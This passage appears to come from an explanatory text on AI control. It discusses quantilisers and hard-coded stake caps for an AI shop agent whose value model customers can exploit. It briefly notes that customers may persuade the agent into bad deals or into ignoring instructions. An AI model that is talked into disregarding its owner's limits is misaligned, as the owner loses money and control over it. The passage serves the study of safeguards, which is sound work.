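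The base distribution has to be both safe and useful. A quantiliser that starts from human actions is unlikely to find a solution that no person would come up with. Small risks also add up, since a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster in each decision becomes a 63 percent chance over 10,000 independent decisions. A quantiliser also restrains only the agent's own planner, so customers who have noticed the shop's mistake can still bring it 500 cameras.

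A cap on stakes limits the damage from customers too. Suppose the shop's payment software requires the owner's approval to pay out more than 50 dollars on one deal or to pay out on more than 20 deals a day. Without that approval, customers can't extract more than 1,000 dollars a day in cash, whatever errors the value model contains. The limit has to be part of the software, because a customer who can persuade the agent to make a bad deal may also persuade it to ignore an instruction.

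Such a cap must cover everything the agent can give away. The collector who buys a 50-dollar box of lenses for 6 dollars takes no cash from the shop, so a limit on payments wouldn't prevent that loss. The owner would also need to limit the value of the stock that can leave the shop, using prices that don't come from the agent's value model. The owner of a chain has to add up the possible losses across all the shops, since 1,000 copies of the agent share the same errors and could together lose a million dollars on the day the exploit becomes known.
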